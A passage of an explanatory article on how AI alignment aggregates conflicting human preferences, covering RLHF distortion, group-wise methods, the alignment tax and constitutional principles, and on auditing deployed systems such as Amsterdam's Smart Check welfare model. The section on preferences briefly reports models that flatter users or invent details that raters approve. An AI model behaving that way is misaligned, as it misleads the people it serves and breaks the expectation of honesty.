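Let N be the model from Nash learning and S the best model allowed. N wins at least half the time against S, so the left side can't be negative and S is at most 1/(4ℓ) times as good as N, which is the formula above. Borda compares each answer with the average rival rather than the best one, so the proof for RLHF has to use the straight lines twice, which produces the square.

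No method can do better from one comparison per user. To show this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that gives one answer a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and a majority that mildly likes everything except that answer. They set the minority's size so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then don't distinguish that answer from the others, although its average utility is 1/(4ℓ) times theirs. Nash learning doesn't pick the plain-language answer in the diagnosis example either, because with only two answers it picks the majority's favourite, as RLHF does.

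If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is evenly split between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer could then maximise any welfare function, including one that protects the worst-off. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

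### Where the comparisons come from

The exponential result for RLHF needs a particular mismatch, which a small example can show. Take β = 5, with 97 per cent of users in one group and 3 per cent in another:

| Answer | Utility for 97% | Utility for 3% | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Suppose the developer bought comparisons in which 99 per cent of the answers are c, written by a stronger model. The developer's own model almost never writes c, and the penalty keeps c rare, so in practice the model chooses between a and b. Almost all the data on a and b come from contests with c, where b does slightly better than a because a few people value b highly. RLHF therefore favours b, though a is over six times as good on average and wins 71 per cent of direct contests with b. Nash learning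 chooses a because it uses the direct contest. The same reversal can occur at β = 10 when the majority is 99.98 per cent instead of 97 and values a at 0.1 instead of 0.2, if c makes up an even larger share of the data. On average, a is then 500 times as good as b.

If the developer had instead collected comparisons between its own model's answers, half a and half b, RLHF would also have chosen a. RLHF can still pick the worse answer when the data match the model, as it does in the diagnosis example. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that the loss is then limited if RLHF uses *reward clipping*, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. In a representative case, the distortion of RLHF with clipping is of order β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between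 an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the original model. When the two frequencies match, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

The two papers, which share an author, are consistent. Gölz and colleagues consider the worst possible source of comparisons but leave the matching case open. In the later paper, Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and the rewards. Because B is a logarithm, a hundredfold mismatch is only twice as bad as a tenfold one, and they conclude in their summary that the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". A constant factor can still matter to users, so this does not show that RLHF does as well as Nash learning's 2.34. It does give developers an easy precaution, collecting comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train.

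Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any β if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise the same worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Protecting each group

Low distortion guarantees a decent average, but it can still leave a minority with very little. One response is to apply maximin to groups by sorting annotators into groups with similar preferences, fitting a reward model to each group, and training the language model to maximise the lowest group's reward. In the diagnosis example, the model would write b about 55 per cent of the time, which gives both groups 0.545. Always writing b would give 0.5 to the people who can follow either version and 1 to those who can't follow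 technical language. Under maximin, the first group therefore gains 0.045 and the second loses 0.455.

Maximin also needs to know which group is worse off, and comparisons can't show this because they reveal only the gaps between rewards.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a more flexible version, which maximises total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A model's effect on everyone can then be summarised as one list of numbers, and finding the best model within the limits becomes a standard optimisation problem. Maximin is the special case with the tightest limit that can be met. With a floor of 0.5 for each group, a developer would always write *b* and keep the average of 0.70. If the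 floor rose to 0.52, the developer would have to write *a* one time in five, and the average would fall to 0.63.

Another option is to tailor the model to each group. With information about who wants plain language, the chatbot can give each group its favourite answer, for an average of 0.76. This gets harder when groups overlap, because a retired nurse with poor eyesight belongs to several groups but receives one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each one.

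*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) solves this by keeping a separate mix of answers and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee, relative to its own best single mix, that Nash learning gives the whole population. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss.

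They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. The algorithm saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used the ratings of people held back from training to measure welfare. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. These are the average distortions for the worst-treated group:

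| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-wise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning left the worst-off group worse off than no training did. It raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups. The group-wise method avoided this, though its advantage over picking a coffee at random is small. In the test with answers about the sky, random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong. The simulated people in these tests always chose what they rated higher, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover. Adding realistic noise (β = 4) hardly changed the results.

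These are small tests with a few fixed options, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. No one has yet shown the same gains in a full-sized chatbot. The method also requires each user's groups as input for every answer. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that tailoring answers to people can narrow what they read and reinforce what they already think.

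### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave well may make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*, and often credit the idea to Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who discussed it in 2021. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation tests, and that mixing some of the original training text back in recovered much of the loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

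tax = score on general tests before alignment − score after

Recent measurements don't support the claim that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in a definition. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) applied one safety method to four small models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by between −3.15 and +0.69 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds material about well-behaved AI much earlier in training, found an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks.

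An average score can hide a large loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model on preferences and then tested it on three practical tasks. Its score fell by 0.55 on extracting information, which is too little to distinguish from chance, by 3.52 on producing structured data, and by 30.16 on routing requests, the task whose answer format least resembled the preference data. A company that relied on the model for routing would have found it nearly useless.

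The clearest evidence of a real trade-off concerns models trained to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training weakened a model's safety, and that safety training afterwards restored it but reduced the ability to reason. As with fairness, a loss under one method doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable, and part of this one comes from the safety training examples, which another model or a person usually wrote. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote such examples to resemble the model's own writing, and reported that average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher on one safety dataset and 21.2 per cent higher on another than with ordinary fine-tuning, at the same level of safety.

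Models trained as assistants also give less varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions, ten times each. The version trained only on text gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the version trained as an assistant gave 3.58. The study grouped answers by shared wording, so some of the lost variety may be only in phrasing. It also compared the model only before and after all of its assistant training, so it can't show that preference training caused the loss. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) checked the training stages separately and found that answers were already very similar after the first, when the model learns from sample answers, before it sees any comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-tuned models are more varied if one counts only good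 answers.

These studies mostly use models far smaller than the ones people pay for, so their figures may not apply to larger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes that developers should measure safety, preference and usefulness together instead of assuming that alignment causes a loss. For anyone buying or building a system, that means testing it on the tasks it will do, both before and after alignment.

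### Preferences or principles

Even if a developer solved all these problems and maximised exactly what people prefer, the model might still behave badly. People can prefer an answer because it flatters them, or because they can't tell that it is false, as El and Zou's simulated customers did when they chose sales pitches with invented details. *RLHS* (2025) attributes part of this problem to when people give their ratings. For example, a customer who is told that a camera is waterproof rates the assistant highly, and only later discovers that it isn't. The paper's method simulates the consequences of an answer before asking for a rating. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate ratings.

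Better timing helps when people would object once they knew the facts, but not when they know the facts and want something harmful to others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. It proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, just as we expect a doctor to meet the standards of medicine even when a patient would prefer a different prescription. The people affected would negotiate and agree on the standards for the system.

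*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an annotator who compares two answers for a stranger is mostly judging which one better meets some standard, such as accuracy or politeness, rather than reporting their own preference. On this reading, RLHF has always taught models standards without writing them down. It also fixes those standards as they were when the data was collected, although norms keep changing.

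Training on written principles makes the standards explicit. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. It then uses the same list to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons replace human ones in training for harmlessness. A principle such as "explain things in terms the reader can follow" would favour the plain-language diagnosis even if 53 per cent of comparisons favoured the alternative. Outsiders can read the principle and object to it, which is hard to do with a reward model fitted to thousands of anonymous clicks.

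But a second principle, "be as precise as possible", would favour the technical version, and someone would then have to decide which principle comes first. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself a way of combining people's conflicting views, at a higher level, and that applying it still takes discretion. If one AI judge makes all the comparisons, the training data may contain little disagreement, because whoever wrote the principles has already settled it, and users who would have been outvoted under RLHF may not be counted at all. Some of Anthropic's researchers have tried drafting a constitution with public input, which gives more people a say but again requires a way to combine their answers.

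Principles seem a better guide than user preferences when an answer could hurt a third party or when approval is misleading, as when most users like a false answer. When only the user's taste is at stake, such as how long an answer should be, a developer's rule has little authority over what the user wants. A developer can combine the two by using principles to exclude some answers and preferences to choose among the rest.

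## Checking the system once it is in use

A system can pass every test its developers run on past cases before release and still fail in use, whether its objective is a list of principles, a fairness constraint or a welfare weight. Suppose the bank in the lending example levels up and approves 70 applicants in each group. If a factory then closes and the repayment chance of 20 of group A's applicants falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the same cutoffs approve 50 people in A and 70 in B, and the approval rates are now 20 percentage points apart.

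People may also change their behaviour in response to the rule, for example by staying in a bad job because the bank rewards long employment. Decisions can distort the records that developers later learn from. Liu and colleagues describe a 2017 study of police forecasts in which officers watch districts with high recorded crime more closely, and so record still more crime there.

Staff who use a system also make decisions that affect the outcome. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, analysts turn an employer's wishes into search terms, run the search on a vendor's platform and pick a shortlist by hand. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 for the audit firm Eticas. Overall, the outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were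 shortlisted at 79 per cent of the rate for men. The gender gap in shortlisting also fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading estimate for the other.

The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The data didn't include qualifications or work experience, so the gaps don't prove that the agency treated equally qualified people differently. The audit also couldn't separate the software's contribution to the gaps from the analysts', because the vendor kept its matching method secret and the analysts kept no record of their search terms or reasons.

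### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers were already passing suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

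The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a visible contribution from each input. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes the system for the public, also lists income and housing situation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an enforcement employee, who checked whether it merited investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision.

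The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then measured its errors by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
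| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the third row because it reasoned that each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But the fourth row matters more to an applicant who does not merit investigation, because it gives the share of such applicants who were flagged, and there the ratio is 1.7. The ratios differ because the investigators judged that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the third row to match the Dutch figure of 13.7 per cent, 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation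 would still have been flagged, compared with 26 per cent of such Dutch applicants.

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

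To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not merited it. This almost closed the gap between how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. The city did not try to correct any other gap, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

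The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and the investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem.

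Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he could not have justified a pilot that "showed the algorithm contained enormous bias". The city said it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally, and it omits how the pilot went.

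### What the failure proves

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no amount of correction could have made this use of an algorithm fair. Reweighting by nationality, he warned before the pilot, would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had asked the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. (The city's own account on Open Research Amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input" and leaves out this request.)

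Simple arithmetic supports the council's point. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a screen that caught 70 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the rest would flag 21 fraudulent applications and about 49 honest ones, so seven flags in ten would be wrong. Smart Check screened for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags may have been wrong.

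A less sweeping explanation is that the data were too poor to show what such a model can do. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was partly a subjective label. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants in ordinary work. A model trained on such a sample gives scores that are far too high for the public at large. Suppose a score of 0.56 was accurate in a sample where half the cases merited investigation, and that 7 per cent of live applications do. The odds then shrink from 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 to

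1.27 × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of 56 per cent, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cutoff was probably too low and would have been easy to raise.

A low cutoff doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, the staff may have judged them differently, or chance may explain part of the change. If the system wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. With rates of 20 and 24.4 per cent, the interval would just exclude zero. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another 12 months.

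Others think the procedure worked, since the city tested the model on a small scale, published unwelcome results and stopped. They are partly right, but stopping leaves applicants with caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

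The city was right to stop the pilot, even without the disputed bias figures, because Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations and make them better founded, and it did neither. The pilot is weak evidence that fair screening is impossible, because a model with a badly chosen cutoff and doubtful labels would have failed either way. The council's objection still stands, since it is about whether a city should screen every applicant for something so rare.

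### When loans lower credit scores

Amsterdam's staff could check within weeks whether a flag was right. Some effects take longer, and a decision that looks generous on the day can leave people worse off. Liu and colleagues study this with a model of a single round of lending. Each loan changes a borrower's credit score by an expected amount Δ, and people who are refused keep their score on average, so that

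average change in a group = sum over scores of (share of the group at that score) × (share of them approved) × Δ

In Liu and colleagues' example, a borrower's score rises 75 points on repayment and falls 150 on default, so the expected change is Δ = 225p − 150, which is positive when the probability of repayment, p, is above two thirds. A bank that lends to the best applicants first therefore raises the group's average score at the start. As it lends further down the list, the gain peaks, then shrinks to zero and may become a loss. Liu and colleagues call a rise in the average improvement, no change stagnation and a fall decline.

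Groups A and B in the lending example are too creditworthy to show a decline, so imagine a weaker group C. Of its 100 applicants, 10 have a repayment chance of 0.85, 20 of 0.75 and 70 of 0.5. A bank maximises profit subject to equal approval rates in A and C:

| Requirement | Size of A | Approval rate in C | Average change in C's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10% | +4.1 |
| Equal approval rates | Same as C | 30% | +7.9 |
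| Equal approval rates | 4 times C | 40% | +4.1 |
| Equal approval rates | 10 times C | 70% | −7.1 |

The same fairness requirement can help group C, harm it or make no difference to it, depending on the size of group A. When A is ten times as large, each extra percentage point of approvals earns the bank 2.5 in A and loses it 1.5 in C. The bank therefore keeps lending to people in C who are as likely to default as to repay. At an approval rate of 51 per cent, C's average would not have changed.

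Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit alone never lowers a group's average score if a default, relative to the gain from repayment, hurts the bank more than the borrower. They also prove that requiring equal approval rates does lower a group's average score if the score would fall at the other group's usual approval rate and the group is a small enough part of the population. Requiring equal opportunity can cause the same harm. It can also lead the bank to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would to maximise profit, if that group's good borrowers already had the better chance of a loan. Neither requirement is always safer than the other. Both are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it was lending the group too little to begin with.

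Their alternative is to maximise the disadvantaged group's average gain while limiting the loss of profit. If the bank were willing to give up 5 in profit, it would lend only to the 20 people in C at 0.75, which gives the best possible change, +7.9. This requires a good forecast of how a loan affects a borrower, which few lenders have. The model also leaves out any harm from refusal and covers only one round.

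Later research models what happens when the changed population applies again. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer rule ends up better for both the lender and the applicants. Their main condition is that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person less costly to the lender next time than refusing them would. When this holds, putting too little weight on fairness is a mistake even for the lender. In the lending example, a borrower at 0.8 gains 30 points on average, so the condition plausibly holds. The result applies to rules that raise the worse-off group's approvals without lowering anyone else's. If the rule also lowers the other group's approvals, the lender's gains on one group must outweigh its losses on the other.

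The comparison covers only the population after the loans have had their effect, so it leaves out the first round's losses, which the lender still has to absorb. Scoring the lender on accuracy can also be misleading, because its accuracy can improve when it harms a borrower. If a borrower's chance of repaying falls from 0.6 to 0.1, that borrower becomes much easier to classify and the lender's error rate falls.

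Valdrighi and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Somerstep and colleagues that people's responses to decisions can remove the conflict between fairness measures. That conflict depends on the groups having different base rates, and decisions can narrow or widen that difference.

### Who sets the requirement

European Union law requires checks for bias but leaves most of the choices to the company that builds the system. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to cause discrimination and act on what they find. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, education and welfare. These duties are not yet binding. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December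 2027.

A technical standard, prEN 18283, will fill in the detail. European standards bodies opened the draft for comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it asks of a developer:

- Identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- Choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify it.
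- Fix the tolerated error before testing, and treat the system as unacceptable until the tests show otherwise.
- Record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

The draft acknowledges that no system can satisfy every measure at once. It requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. This is a serious omission, because Smart Check looked fair until its pilot. Monitoring a system after release, which the Act separately requires, may catch some of the problems the tests miss.

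Napolitano's main complaint is that only the developer and the authorities see the bias profile. Most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and an applicant would not learn which measure the developer chose or how large a gap it tolerates. Outsiders can still find discrimination, as the campaign group Global Witness did when it placed job advertisements on Facebook in France. Women made up 93 per cent of the people shown the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those shown the one for mechanics. The French equality regulator found this discriminatory under existing law in October 2025, though Meta rejects the ruling.

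Under the American doctrine of *disparate impact*, a firm must justify a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In his April 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. That December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

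However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and workers can still sue. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing in 2015. The doctrine is less secure in credit, where it rests largely on a regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove it from that regulation. Lenders should work from the regulation's current text, since older federal guidance may mislead them. States can also act on their own, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

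A legal duty to audit may achieve little without enforcement. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study which found that only 5 per cent of the employers it covered had posted an audit. In that study, 96 per cent of the published audits reported passing results, but employers with bad results had a strong incentive not to publish them.

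### What to monitor, and when to stop

Monitoring needs to distinguish real fairness gaps from noise. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) compares two rules for deciding when to intervene, using 38 audits. Immediate correction was warranted in 32 audits under the rule based only on the size of the gap, but in 8 under the rule that also included the strength of the evidence. The other cases need more data, and an operator who dismissed them all would miss some real harm.

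A threshold that suits one population may not suit another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) proposes simulating a fair world many times for the population under audit and measuring the gap that appears by chance in each simulation. The auditor then sets the threshold for that population at the level that only 5 per cent of the simulated gaps exceed.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair system has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. This matters for software such as the tool in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), which computes fairness measures continuously while a system runs. Operators can require stronger evidence at each check, or confirm an alarm on fresh cases before acting.

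Measuring errors also requires records of outcomes and of the groups people belong to. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may prevent an operator from collecting group records. Without them, the operator can watch for shifts in the applicants and scores but cannot tell which groups the errors affect. Amsterdam partly got round the privacy rules that restrict outside auditors by running journalists' tests on its own computers and returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this arrangement is the first of its kind (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

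Before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the pilot, operators should write down the conditions for stopping the system. If a wrong decision could deprive someone of income or liberty, they should first run the system without acting on its output, and stop acting on it again whenever there is too little evidence to judge the system.

| What to monitor | Result that should stop the system |
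|---|---|
| Performance on the main aim, with the old process still handling a random share of cases | No improvement on the old process after a number of cases fixed in advance |
| Outcomes at each score, including a random sample of the people the system did not flag | Scores no longer match outcomes, and changing the cutoff or retraining does not help |
| Wrong decisions by group and by combinations of groups, with margins of error | A gap above the tolerance that chance is unlikely to explain and that the operator cannot promptly correct |
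| Who applies, compared with who is eligible | The rule is driving a group away |
| How often staff override the system, for each group | Staff approve flags without checking them, or their overrides create a gap that the system alone did not have |
| What happens to people months later | The group that the objective was meant to help is worse off than under the old process |
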